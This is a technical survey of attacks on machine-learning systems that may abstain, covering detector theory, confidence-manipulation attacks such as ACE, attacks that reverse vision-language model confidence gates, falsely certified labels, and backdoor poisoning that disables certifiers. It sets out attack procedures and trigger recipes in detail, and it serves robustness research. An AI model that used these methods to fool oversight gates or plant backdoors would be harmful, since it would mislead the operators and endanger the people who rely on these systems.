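*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a system that may abstain has only a slightly easier task than one that must always answer, even though it need only detect that something is wrong.

Suppose that genuine inputs on the line only have the values 0.15 and −0.15. A detector that accepts these two values and rejects everything else will catch any change smaller than 0.30. A classifier that always picks the nearer value gives the right label after any change smaller than 0.15. Rejecting inputs therefore doubles the size of change the system can withstand, and Tramèr shows that it can never do more than that. He compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

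The general proof turns any detector into a classifier. Suppose that for most inputs the detector labels the original correctly and, after any change up to size ε, either still labels it correctly or rejects it. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for a point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
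3. If there is no such point, guess.

If the attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is within ε/2 of the altered input, and so within ε of the original. The detector never accepts a wrong label that close to the original, so the classifier returns the right one. The classifier's error rate is therefore no higher than the detector's.

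The proof assumes very little about the data or the network, but it assumes unlimited computing time. Nobody knows how to do the search in step 2 efficiently for a deep network, so the classifier is mainly theoretical.

Tramèr uses this result to judge whether published claims are plausible. Suppose one paper reports a classifier that is right 90% of the time under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, and another reports a detector with the same success rate at 8/255. The classifier claim would surprise specialists, because the best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%. The detector claim implies the classifier claim, even though it sounds more modest. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

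This does not prove the 12 claims false, because much better classifiers may exist but be too slow to run. Tramèr answers that robust classification appears to be limited more by a lack of training data than by computing time, and his construction uses no extra data. That is a judgement about the state of research, though other researchers had gone on to break many of these detectors.

The conversion also works in the other direction, from a classifier to a detector. Tramèr's detector rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it has a different label. A certifier performs the same check, and he notes that a certified classifier is a practical, approximate version of it. The proof requires a point halfway between any two inputs, which exists under the usual measures of distance between images. The detector's accuracy on unaltered inputs is only as high as the classifier's accuracy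 under attack. Built from the 79% classifier, it would reject or mislabel about a fifth of all inputs even when nobody is attacking. It is also open to degradation attacks because it uses the same check as a certifier.

Limits on classifiers, including the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved, carry over to detectors. Tramèr writes that a limit on classifiers for changes of size ε applies to detectors at ε/2, but this looks like a slip. His theorem supports the limit only at 2ε, as one would expect if the option to reject helps.

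### A setting in which a system has to abstain

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) reach a more favourable result by changing what the attacker can do. Shortly before its final step, a neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers called *features*. A tiny change to an image can shift its features a long way. Balcan and colleagues therefore let the attacker move the features any distance, but only in a direction chosen at random.

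If the classifier must always return a label, an attacker who can move an input any distance in a random direction through feature space succeeds with a probability of about one half or more on almost every input from at least one class. The classifier has to label every point in an enormous ball around all the data, so at least one class fills no more than half of the ball. A random point in the ball then has at least an even chance of having some other label. The attacker can reach such a point by picking a random direction and a suitable distance, and the ball is so large that the starting point among the data hardly matters. Designers can change the decision boundary to protect one class, but this makes another class vulnerable.

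A classifier that can abstain does much better. Balcan and colleagues analyse a simple one that finds the nearest training example in feature space, returns its label if the distance is below a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. To cause a wrong label, the attacker has to land within τ of a training example from another class. With *m* training examples, *n* features and a distance *r* to the nearest example of another class, the probability that a random direction makes this possible is at most about

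*m* × (*c*τ/*r*)ⁿ⁻¹

where *c* is a constant. The exponent makes this tiny when there are many features. With a million training examples, 101 features and *c*τ/*r* equal to one half, the bound is below 10⁻²⁴. A smaller τ makes the system safer still, but it then abstains on more unaltered inputs.

This security depends on the direction being random. An attacker who could choose the direction would move the features onto an example of another class, and Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker always succeeds. Real attackers choose their changes carefully, so the random-direction setting is most realistic when a change has side effects that the attacker cannot control, perhaps a shift in brightness or contrast.

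An attacker who wants the system to abstain also always succeeds, whatever the random direction. The number of training examples is finite, so a long enough move ends further than τ from all of them. The result shows that abstention can prevent nearly every wrong label in this setting, but it also lets the attacker make the classifier abstain at will.

### When an abstention counts as a success

The robustness measures used by Tramèr and by Balcan and colleagues count an abstention on an altered input as a success, as do many published evaluations. Tramèr counts the rejection of an unaltered input as an error, which rules out the trivial defence of rejecting everything. A detector could still get a perfect score by labelling every original correctly and rejecting every input with even one altered pixel. That score is appropriate if only wrong labels cause harm, but an attacker could force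 this detector to abstain by changing one pixel.

Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, instead attach a cost to rejecting altered inputs. The cost is "stratified", meaning that it depends on the size of the change and never increases as the change grows. Rejecting an almost intact input can therefore carry a high cost, while rejecting one that the attacker has altered a great deal carries little or no cost.

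On the line, suppose that rejecting an unaltered input has a loss of 1 and that the loss falls steadily to 0 for a change of 0.10. To force an abstention on the input at 0.15, the attacker has to move it by about 0.05, and the rejection then has a loss of 0.5. The older measure would have assigned it a loss of 0. Rejecting the input after a move to 0.06, a change of 0.09, has a loss of only 0.1. Evaluators using this scheme therefore have to look for the smallest change that triggers an abstention. Attacks designed to cause wrong labels often use the whole permitted change, so they would make the system look better than it is.

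The size of a change is a reasonable guide to whether a rejection was justified, since a heavily altered input may no longer warrant an answer, but it is a poor guide to the consequences for the operator. A patient whose scan joins a three-week queue waits just as long however much the attacker altered the image. An evaluation for a particular hospital or car would have to weight rejections by the consequences of using the fallback, as the formulas of Lorenz and colleagues do.

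### Applicants who adapt to the threshold

In *strategic classification*, the people being judged alter their data to get a favourable decision rather than to damage the system, as when a job applicant embellishes a CV. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) study this setting with a classifier that can abstain. An organisation first announces its classifier and its rule for abstaining. Each applicant then decides whether to alter their data. An applicant gains 1 from a favourable decision but loses an amount that grows with the size of the alteration. The organisation loses up to 1 from a wrong decision and *c* from an abstention.

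Alkarmi and colleagues prove that with the best possible abstention rule, the organisation does at least as well as it would without the option to abstain, whatever the value of *c*. This follows almost immediately, because "never abstain" is one of the rules it can choose. The important assumption is that the organisation finds the best rule, which requires it to predict how applicants will respond. A badly chosen threshold can easily be worse than none. Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that an organisation facing manipulation should not abstain on a strictly smaller set of inputs than it would if everyone were honest, assuming that the applicants the classifier favours really are more likely to be qualified.

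In their worked example, applicants' scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Suppose that nobody finds it worthwhile to raise a score by more than 1 and that *c*, the loss from each abstention, is 0.3. Without abstention, all applicants between −1 and 0 raise their scores to 0 and get in. They are a quarter of the total, so the organisation's average loss is 0.25. Its best rule is to abstain on all scores between −1 and 1. Unqualified applicants then no longer find it worthwhile to reach an accepted score, so they leave their data alone, and the organisation abstains on those between −1 and 0. Its average loss drops to 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075. The qualified applicants between 0 and 1, another quarter of the total, now have to exaggerate their scores to be accepted, and the organisation's loss does not include the effort this takes them.

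Abstention can also make manipulation worse. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 3, the best rule is to accept a favourable decision only at a score of 2. The share of all applicants who are unqualified and manipulate falls from a half to a quarter, but each of them must raise their score by more, and the average amount of manipulation by unqualified applicants rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by more than 4, abstention does not reduce the organisation's loss.

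This model assumes that nobody benefits from an abstention, which is its most important assumption for forced abstention. It also assumes that the organisation wants accurate decisions, but the dishonest lender does not. A lemma by Rabanser and colleagues shows that the owner of a machine learning model can make it uncertain about a chosen group of inputs without changing their labels.

The guarantee that the best rule is never worse than no abstention would still hold if the attacker wanted to cause abstentions, since an organisation that never abstains cannot be forced to. The advice against abstaining less might fail against such an attacker. If the organisation abstained on scores between −1 and 1, a rival could send a qualified applicant's application to manual review by lowering its score from 1.1 to 0.9. If the organisation abstained only between −0.2 and 0.2, the rival would have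 to lower the score by more than 0.9.

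## Experiments that alter inputs to change a model's confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, measured how far a small change to a photograph can move the confidence of an ordinary image classifier, which the proofs do not establish. Their attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), leaves the predicted labels unchanged but makes a model more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers.

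### ACE: the same labels in the wrong order

ACE treats each image separately:

1. Work out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's confidence in the label it has predicted. The network's gradient gives this in one calculation.
2. If the label is correct, change every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If the label is wrong, change every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it.
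3. Run the model again. If the label is still the same, keep the altered image. Otherwise halve ε and retry, up to 15 times, and leave the image alone if nothing works.

If a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.86 and a wrong one has 0.83, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.02 gives 0.84 and 0.85. No threshold can then accept the correct prediction without also accepting the wrong one. To change the correct prediction's label, an attacker would have to push the image to the decision boundary, where a second class scores as high as the first. ACE needs smaller changes because it only has to change how predictions rank by confidence. It does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction outranks a correct one, whereas a misclassification attack fails if it stops short of the boundary.

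Galil and El-Yaniv tested five networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the damage by the *area under the risk–coverage curve*, the selective risk averaged over all coverages. The table gives this average for a *white-box* attacker, who knows the network's weights. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network | Accuracy, with or without attack | Mean selective risk, no attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
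|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 6.7% | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 8.1% | 36.2% | 57.2% |

With ε = 0.005, a user who kept only the 20% of EfficientNetB0's answers with the highest confidence would get almost nothing but errors.

An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, so a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one level, and saving the image would usually round it away. An attacker can use such small changes only by writing numbers directly into the network's input. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one level and could survive in a file.

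ACE also has a *black-box* version, which is less effective but doesn't need the target's weights. The attacker computes the changes on ten ResNet50 networks of their own and queries the target only for its labels. In this version, EfficientNetB0's mean selective risk rose to 18.5% at ε = 0.005 and 30.1% at 0.05. Both versions require the true label of every image, since the attacker must know which predictions should lose confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels, and that some attackers may not care whether predictions are correct. For example, an attacker may want a lender's model to be confident in every approval and uncertain about every refusal.

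The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain. A separate output, the selector, decides which predictions to accept. On CIFAR-10, ACE raised one version's selective risk from 0.67% to 8.29% at a coverage of 77.8%. That version mislabelled 6.46% of all images, so accepting every error at that coverage would give a selective risk of 8.30%. Under attack, the selector therefore accepted almost all of the errors. The most damaging attack targeted the softmax score, not the selector.

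These measurements hold coverage fixed, which hides part of the harm. In a deployed system the confidence threshold is fixed instead, so an attack that lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions would also cause many abstentions. ImageNet scores also count all mistakes equally, so they cannot show how often an accepted error would matter in a hospital or on a road.

ACE is now mainly of historical interest. It takes a single step per image, and an iterative version was already expected to do better when ACE was published. Later researchers developed attacks that do not need true labels, attacked other kinds of output and tested defences.

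### Attacks without true labels

The overconfidence attack that Ledda and colleagues tested in 2023 lowers the uncertainty of every prediction, right or wrong. This can raise selective risk when the threshold is fixed. If all 1,000 images in the earlier example pass the threshold, coverage rises to 100% and selective risk rises from 5% to 12%, the model's ordinary error rate. ACE can push selective risk above that rate because it also removes correct answers from the accepted set, but it needs the labels to do this.

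One set of experiments on CIFAR-10 attacked three kinds of uncertainty estimate, with changes of 1/255 to 8/255 per pixel. The first two were Monte Carlo dropout and *deep ensembles*, which combine the predictions of several separately trained networks (five in this case). The third, DUQ, measures how far an image's features lie from a central point for each class. The most effective attack on dropout and ensembles increased the model's confidence in the class it already ranked highest. DUQ was easier to attack because it runs the network only once and because moving an image's features towards the nearest central point directly lowers the uncertainty.

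The researchers also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from classes the networks had never seen, and altered the unfamiliar ones. As the changes grew, filtering by uncertainty began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

Deep ensembles were the least robust method in Ledda and colleagues' tests, which seems to contradict Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE experiments, where ensembles were harder to attack than single networks, at least when the changes were tiny. At ε = 0.0005, an ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks had a mean selective risk of 13.4%, half that of a single network, but at ε = 0.005 its risk was 51.1% and the advantage had nearly gone. However, Ledda and colleagues measured how close to zero an attacker could bring the disagreement among the networks, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv measured whether right answers still ranked above wrong ones in confidence.

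For *semantic segmentation*, where a network labels every pixel, the attacks targeted the labels as well as the confidence. An attack that only tried to reduce uncertainty left much of it along the edges of objects, where it is naturally high. Another attack made the network label the whole image as background, which removed both the object and the uncertainty from the output. In a driving system, the network would miss a pedestrian, and no confidence threshold could catch the error. The evidence is two example images, which show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

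The attacker in all these experiments knows the weights but not the true labels. Ledda and colleagues tested no defence.

Obadinma and colleagues covered both overconfidence and underconfidence in *Calibration Attack* (2024). According to Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, they proposed four attacks that aim to break the match between confidence and accuracy:

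- an overconfidence attack;
- an underconfidence attack;
- a maximum miscalibration attack, which follows ACE's rule and so needs the true labels;
- a random confidence attack, which gives each input a random target. It does less damage but is harder to notice, because the scores still look natural.

An attack can break a model's calibration without reversing the ranking of its predictions by confidence. Suppose an attacker lowers a group of scores from 0.90 to 0.70 while 90% of the predictions in that group remain correct. With a threshold of 0.80, the system now abstains on all of them. If the attacker lowers all other scores in proportion, the better predictions still rank higher, and an operator who noticed could repair the damage by lowering the threshold, whereas no threshold could repair a reversed ranking.

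Obadinma and colleagues also proposed two defences. One trains the network on images altered by the maximum miscalibration attack. The other, compression scaling, spreads low scores over a higher range after the model has run. If this rescaling preserves the order of the scores, it may help against underconfidence but cannot undo an attack like ACE.

### Does adversarial training protect the confidence score?

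In *adversarial training*, the standard defence against misclassification attacks, developers alter each training image to cause an error and teach the network the right label for the altered version. Galil and El-Yaniv reported that this gave no significant protection against ACE, though their figures show some protection at the smaller ε. With ε = 0.0005, the adversarially trained network had a mean selective risk of 14.5%, against 29.2% for the ordinary one. With ε = 0.005, the risks were similar, at about 57% and 55%. They tested only one adversarially trained network, and its training method was designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

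The 2024 study reaches a more favourable conclusion. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network less confident, which leaves an overconfidence attack with further to go. For two classes, they derive the probability that such a network should give to a class whose true probability is *z*:

*z* − β(2*z* − 1)

Here β is the largest shift in probability that an attacker can cause. If *z* is 0.90 and β is 0.20, the network outputs 0.74. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would abstain on this input even when nobody is attacking, although the prediction is right 90% of the time. An operator could lower the threshold, but would then give up some of the protection against attacks.

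The researchers tested the idea on 23 published networks that had undergone adversarial training, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the highest and lowest uncertainty an attacker could produce within the permitted change, and called the difference the *uncertainty span*. The span covers both underconfidence and overconfidence attacks and requires no true labels. They measured uncertainty as *entropy*, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten classes share it equally. On CIFAR-10, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, excluding one network whose structure probably prevented the attack's search method from working. On ImageNet, where entropy can reach 6.9, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27.

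Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were still underconfident after an overconfidence attack, but half of the ImageNet networks became overconfident. One network's ability to distinguish images of unfamiliar classes from images of familiar ones fell from well above chance to well below it, a failure that the averages obscured.

The attacks were designed to change uncertainty and used the networks' weights, so they tested the networks against an attacker with knowledge of the defence. However, the results do not include the same tests on an undefended network, so they cannot show how much of the resistance came from adversarial training.

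An attacker who can change a model's confidence only slightly may still be able to rank a wrong prediction above a correct one. For example, if a network gives a correct prediction a confidence of 0.62 and a wrong one 0.58, an attacker who can move each score by 0.05 can reverse their order, to 0.57 and 0.63. If a second network gives 0.95 and 0.60, the correct prediction stays ahead even if the attacker can move each score three times as far, by 0.15, because the scores can get no closer than 0.80 and 0.75.

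#### Evidential adversarial training

In the July 2026 preprint *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt evaluated adversarially trained networks as systems that may abstain from predicting. They compared six training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under identical conditions and added their own, *evidential adversarial training* (EV-AT).

An EV-AT network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the class probabilities. With evidence of 17, 1 and 0 for three classes, the adjusted amounts are 18, 2 and 1, so the first class gets a probability of 18/21, or 0.86. With evidence of 1, 0 and 0, it gets 0.50. During training, an algorithm searches for the change to each image that most distorts the logarithms of the adjusted amounts, and the network learns to keep those logarithms steady under that change.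 This trains the network against attacks on the evidence behind its confidence score, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses attacks on the label.

Sournac and colleagues prove that if every logarithm moves by at most ρ, every probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.05 the factor is about 1.11, so even this small drift could lower a probability of 0.86 to about 0.78, below a threshold of 0.80. Training encourages the drift to stay small but does not guarantee it.

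The main measure is the share of all inputs that the model accepts but misclassifies, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, averaged over attacked and unaltered images, EV-AT scored 6.52, compared with 7.68 for the strongest of the six older methods. Its average accuracy was also higher, at 71.8% compared with 70.3%. The older methods performed poorly at strict settings. To keep selective risk under attack at 5%, three of them could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of inputs.

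Sournac and colleagues conclude that better resistance to misclassification often comes with a worse uncertainty ranking. One of their examples is IKL-AT, a method that had higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training but a worse score on the main measure, 8.00 against 7.85 (lower is better). IKL-AT scored better on attacked images, at about 11.8 against 12.5, but worse on unaltered images, at about 4.2 against 3.2. Its worse overall score therefore came from unaltered images, which matters because most systems spend most of their time in normal operation.

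The benchmark's attacks, AutoAttack and projected gradient descent, use the network's weights and the true labels to find inputs that the network misclassifies. The results show whether a network accepts errors that an attacker has caused. They are weak evidence about attacks that change confidence without changing the predicted label, and weaker still about forced abstention, which would target inputs the network classifies correctly. CIFAR images are also only 32 pixels wide, far smaller than a mammogram or a road scene, and Sournac and colleagues list larger datasets, segmentation and video as future work.

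### Vision-language models: the same answer, another confidence

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a question and answers in words. Some systems add a confidence gate, which either accepts the model's answer or defers to a person. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026), a preprint like the EV-AT study, is the most thorough test so far of whether an attacker can reverse the gate's decisions.

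The attacker here must preserve the model's whole answer, whereas ACE had to preserve only one label. After altering an image, the researchers generated the answer again and discarded the image if any character had changed. They also saved each image in ordinary 8-bit form, so none of the changes were too small to store in an image file. Each pixel could change by up to 8/255, about six times the 0.005 used in the ACE experiments.

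The researchers attacked four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters: InternVL3.5, Molmo2, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3. Each model answered questions from three benchmarks of everyday photographs, GQA, VQAv2 and POPE. For each of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark, the researchers chose 1,000 items, half of which the model had answered correctly. They tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words, several *probes* (small classifiers that read the model's internal activations) and a score for how stable the answer is when those activations are disturbed.

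The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. Without an attack, the median AUROC across the seven confidence scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. Under attack, the median was 0.09 or lower for all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and 83 of the 84 individual AUROC values were below chance.

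That attacker knew the weights and which answers were correct. A second, much more realistic attacker did not know which answers were correct and used the model's confidence in the unaltered image as a guide, pushing high scores down and low scores up. AUROC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 for the two scores on which the researchers could test this fairly. Designers who make a confidence score better at separating right answers from wrong ones also make it a better guide for this attacker.

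#### Why one score held out

The single exception was one probe on Molmo2 with POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain it by splitting all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer into those with the same wording and those with different wording. If *w* is the share of pairs with the same wording, then

AUROC = *w* × AUROC (same wording) + (1 − *w*) × AUROC (different wording)

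When a model gives two "yes" answers, one right and one wrong, a confidence score can distinguish them only by using the image. If an attacker can move both scores over overlapping ranges, the scores no longer separate the two answers. The ranges overlapped in 99.8% of such pairs for InternVL3.5 on POPE, but in only 36% for the Molmo2 probe. The probe's score was the only one the attack failed to reverse, but it was still useless for a gate because its AUROC under attack was 0.52 (0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467), which is within the margin of error of chance.

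The researchers also tested longer answers, all of them different, with median lengths between 77 and 97 tokens (words or word fragments) on three models and 25.5 on Molmo2. The attack reversed the ranking of two widely used probes on Gemma 3 and Molmo2, but on InternVL3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision the probes stayed between 0.58 and 0.62. The researchers checked several possible reasons for this difference, including model size and answer length, but none predicted it. The simplest score, the probability of the answer's words, fell on all four models.

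Preserving a model's answer fixes only which word is most probable at each step, so an attack can still change the probabilities of the other possible words. The confidence might therefore have changed because the model really had become less sure. To test this, the researchers limited how far the full set of probabilities could move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a limit of 0.2 at each position, one probe kept on average 62% of the reversal, and with a limit of 0.05 it kept 36%. Some of the attack's effect therefore comes from changing the probabilities of other words, but a good deal of it does not.

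#### A gate that makes matters worse

Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a gate that combined several scores. They set its threshold so that 10% of wrong answers passed on unaltered images, and kept it fixed during the attack. In the worst case, the attack made the gate accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For InternVL3.5 on POPE, selective risk rose from 25.6% to 81.8%. Accepting every answer would have given a selective risk of 50%, since half of the test items were wrong by design.

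Real models are usually right more than half the time, so the researchers reweighted the results to match each model's natural error rate. The gated system was less accurate than one with no gate in all twelve combinations when the attacker targeted the gate itself, and still in eight of them when the attacker targeted a confidence score the gate didn't use.

#### Defences against an attacker who knows them

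The researchers trained probes to resist the attack, then attacked those probes directly. On Gemma 3 with POPE, a lightly protected probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on unaltered images and 0.06 under attack. The strongest protection raised the AUROC under attack to 0.39 but lowered it to 0.63 on unaltered images. The researchers had decided beforehand that a defence would need to exceed 0.55 under attack and still rank answers about unaltered images better than a guess based on the answers' wording. No defence met this standard, though one reached 0.54 under attack. They retrained only the probes. Retraining the whole network, as EV-AT does for classifiers, might work better.

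A second defence gives the image, question and answer to a separate model, a *verifier*, and asks whether the answer is right. How well this works depends on the attacker's access to the verifier:

| Attacker's access to the verifier | Mean AUROC over 12 pairs of models |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.66 |
| None; attack aimed only at the answering model | 0.57 |
| Can see its decisions | 0.60 |
| Can see its scores | 0.48 |
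| Knows its weights | 0.29 |

The second and third rows are too close to rank. The first attacker already knew which answers were correct, and searching with only yes-or-no decisions did not reliably improve on that. Keeping the verifier's weights and scores secret is therefore useful, but the verifier was only moderately good to begin with. The answers that best withstood the attacks were the ones the verifier had been most certain about from the start.

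Compressing the image takes less computation. Saving it as a medium-quality JPEG removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the model's confidence. Randomized smoothing appeared to work against attacks designed for the undefended model, but failed when the attacker took the smoothing into account.

The white-box requirement limits where these attacks apply. The attacker needs the weights of the answering model, control over the image file and a fresh calculation for every image, since changes made for one model did little to another. Anyone can download the weights of the four models, so a company that builds on one of them is exposed if strangers can upload images. But an attacker on the pavement cannot set individual pixels in a car's camera image or check the answer before the car acts on it. The experiments did not include attacks on methods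 that ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. The simulated gate also leaves out the person it defers to, who might be overwhelmed by the extra cases or might spot the altered picture, since close inspection reveals some of the changes.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Vo, Haq and colleagues attacked classifiers protected by randomized smoothing in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. Unlike a degradation attack, which removes the certificate from a correct prediction, their attack aims to get a wrong prediction certified. They showed that an attacker can alter an ImageNet photograph in ways people find hard to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it and the certifier issues a certificate with a large radius. Earlier attacks with the same aim needed much more visible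 changes. The attacker knows the model's weights and the amount of noise the smoothing adds. A version of the defence that removes the noise from images before classifying them held up best, but it was still vulnerable.

These certificates are still formally valid. With any certifier, an attacker who wants a wrong label certified for a correctly labelled photograph must change the photograph by more than the certified radius. The operator sees the radius but not the original photograph, so they cannot tell how much it was changed.

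Vo and colleagues therefore warn against treating a large radius as a sign that the label is right, as a system does when it accepts predictions above a minimum radius. The experiments do not show whether an attacker could make such changes through a real sensor, or whether a second sensor would expose them. In the experiments, a failed attempt to obtain a false certificate sometimes caused a denial of service instead, because the certifier abstained.

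## Experiments with poisoned training and calibration data

An attacker who tampers with the training or calibration data does most of the work once, before the system goes into service, whereas one who alters inputs usually has to calculate a new change for every image. Once the poisoned system is in service, a fixed mark on an image may be enough to make it abstain, and some attacks need no mark.

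### Backdoors that make a certifier fail

*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023; earlier version 2021) describes two ways to plant a backdoor that stops a certifier from issuing certificates. The buyer of a safety-critical model will probably test its accuracy and certification rate on clean images, so the attacker has to leave both intact. The certifier should fail only on images with the trigger, which in these experiments is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the upper left corner.

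In the *direct attack*, the attacker trains the model and supplies it to the victim. The attacker adds a penalty to the training objective for any triggered image that would receive a certificate, which requires the correct class's lowest possible score to be above every other class's highest. The penalty drops to zero once the correct class's range of possible scores overlaps with that of any other class. Two more terms in the objective reward accuracy and wide gaps between classes on clean images.

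In the *indirect attack*, the victim trains the model and the attacker can only add images to the training data. Each added image contains the trigger and has a random label, and the number of added images equals 1% of the clean data. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, this means 600 extra images, about 60 for each label.

Random labels narrow the gaps between scores because a triggered image could have any label, whatever digit it shows. The network minimizes its average error on such images by giving all ten digits similar scores. For example, a clean 7 might get a score of 9 for "7" and 2 for the runner-up. If the permitted changes can move each score by up to 1.5, "7" cannot fall below 7.5 and the runner-up cannot rise above 3.5, so the certifier issues a certificate. With the white square, the two scores might be 3.1 and 2.9. The same changes could move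 them to 1.6 and 4.4, so the certifier cannot issue one.

#### Results on handwritten digits

Lorenz and colleagues trained small four-layer networks in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and *provable training*, which uses a certifier's bounds to widen the gaps between classes. The table gives the share of predictions certified at a radius of 0.02, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Attack and training method | Clean images, no attack | Clean images, after attack | Triggered images, after attack |
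|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 97.3% | 97.1% | 14.6% |
| Indirect, ordinary training | 87.5% | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Indirect, adversarial training | 92.1% | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| Indirect, provable training | 97.3% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

The white square does no harm by itself, since in models without a backdoor the certifier passed triggered images about as often as clean ones (97.2% with provable training, for example). A second certifier, DeepPoly, gave almost the same results on the poisoned models.

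These backdoors also reduced accuracy on triggered images, to 46.9% in the direct attack. An attacker who trains the model can prevent this by adding a fourth term that rewards correct labels on triggered images. With this term, accuracy on those images stayed at 98.6%, while the certified share at a radius of 0.05 fell from 94.8% to zero. The certified share at a radius of 0.01 was still 95.7%, because a network that labels an image confidently usually keeps that label under a tiny change.

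The headline figure of "up to 95 percentage points" comes from this fall at 0.05. The 2021 abstract attributes the figure to 1% of poisoned data, but the largest fall from poisoning alone in the 2021 results was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5% with ordinary training at a radius of 0.02. Even that figure is uncertain, because the main results give 15.6% instead of 3.5% for the same settings, and their largest fall from poisoning is 77 points. The published version's abstract instead claims that with 1% of poisoned data, the trigger can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs. In the 2021 results, poisoning reduced the certified share to zero only in models that had certified between 4% and 34% of triggered images beforehand, so a system built on one of these models would abstain on most inputs even without an attack.

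#### Certified and wrong

With provable training at larger radii, the certifier passed 84.7% of triggered images at a radius of 0.04 and 93.6% at 0.05 after the indirect attack, nearly as many as before it. Yet the mean accuracy of these models on triggered images was 8.8%, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits.

Lorenz and colleagues suspect that provable training puts so much weight on large margins that, without meaningful labels to learn from, the network predicts arbitrary labels with large margins. If a network labelled every triggered image "3", its predictions would be easy to certify, because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable.

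The 8.8% appears to be an average over models for five radii, so the model for radius 0.05 may have been more accurate. Its accuracy was at most 44%, even if the other four models got every triggered image wrong. About half of the triggered images, and probably many more, therefore got a wrong label with a valid certificate. The attack was designed to force abstentions, but it barely changed the abstention rate and caused false acceptances instead.

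#### Traffic signs and larger networks

On photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, Lorenz and colleagues tested only the indirect attack. With provable training, the share of triggered images that could be certified fell from 83.0% to 40.8% at a radius of 0.005, and from 73.4% to 32.2% at 0.01. With adversarial training, it fell from 63.1% to 17.5% at 0.005. The attack was less well hidden than on digits, because with ordinary and adversarial training it also lowered the certified share of clean images by 6 to 8 percentage points. A developer might notice this drop by comparing the model with one trained on older data.

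The certificates in these tests covered only tiny changes to an image, since a radius of 0.005 is barely more than one brightness level. For a larger network with six convolutional layers, the certifier could not certify any images at 0.01, even clean ones. At 0.003, less than one brightness level, it certified 50% of clean images and 32% of triggered ones. Few operators would deploy a system that abstains on half of its clean inputs, so the experiments are better evidence about small networks than about the kind that would steer a car. The experiments also used a digital trigger rather than a real sticker, and did not include a fallback with limited capacity.

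#### Why ordinary backdoor defences failed

*Fine-pruning* removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, because those neurons may hide a backdoor, and then briefly trains the model further on clean data. When Lorenz and colleagues removed three quarters of the 128 neurons in one layer, the certifier passed 38.0% of triggered digits, up from 15.6% but still far below the 90.8% for clean digits.

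*Neural Cleanse* searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to a given label, and flags the model if one label requires a much smaller change than the others. *Trojan network detection* reconstructs inputs that activate certain neurons unusually strongly, then checks how much the class scores change. Both defences missed the backdoor because they look for a favoured wrong label, which an attacker who only wants the model to abstain does not need.

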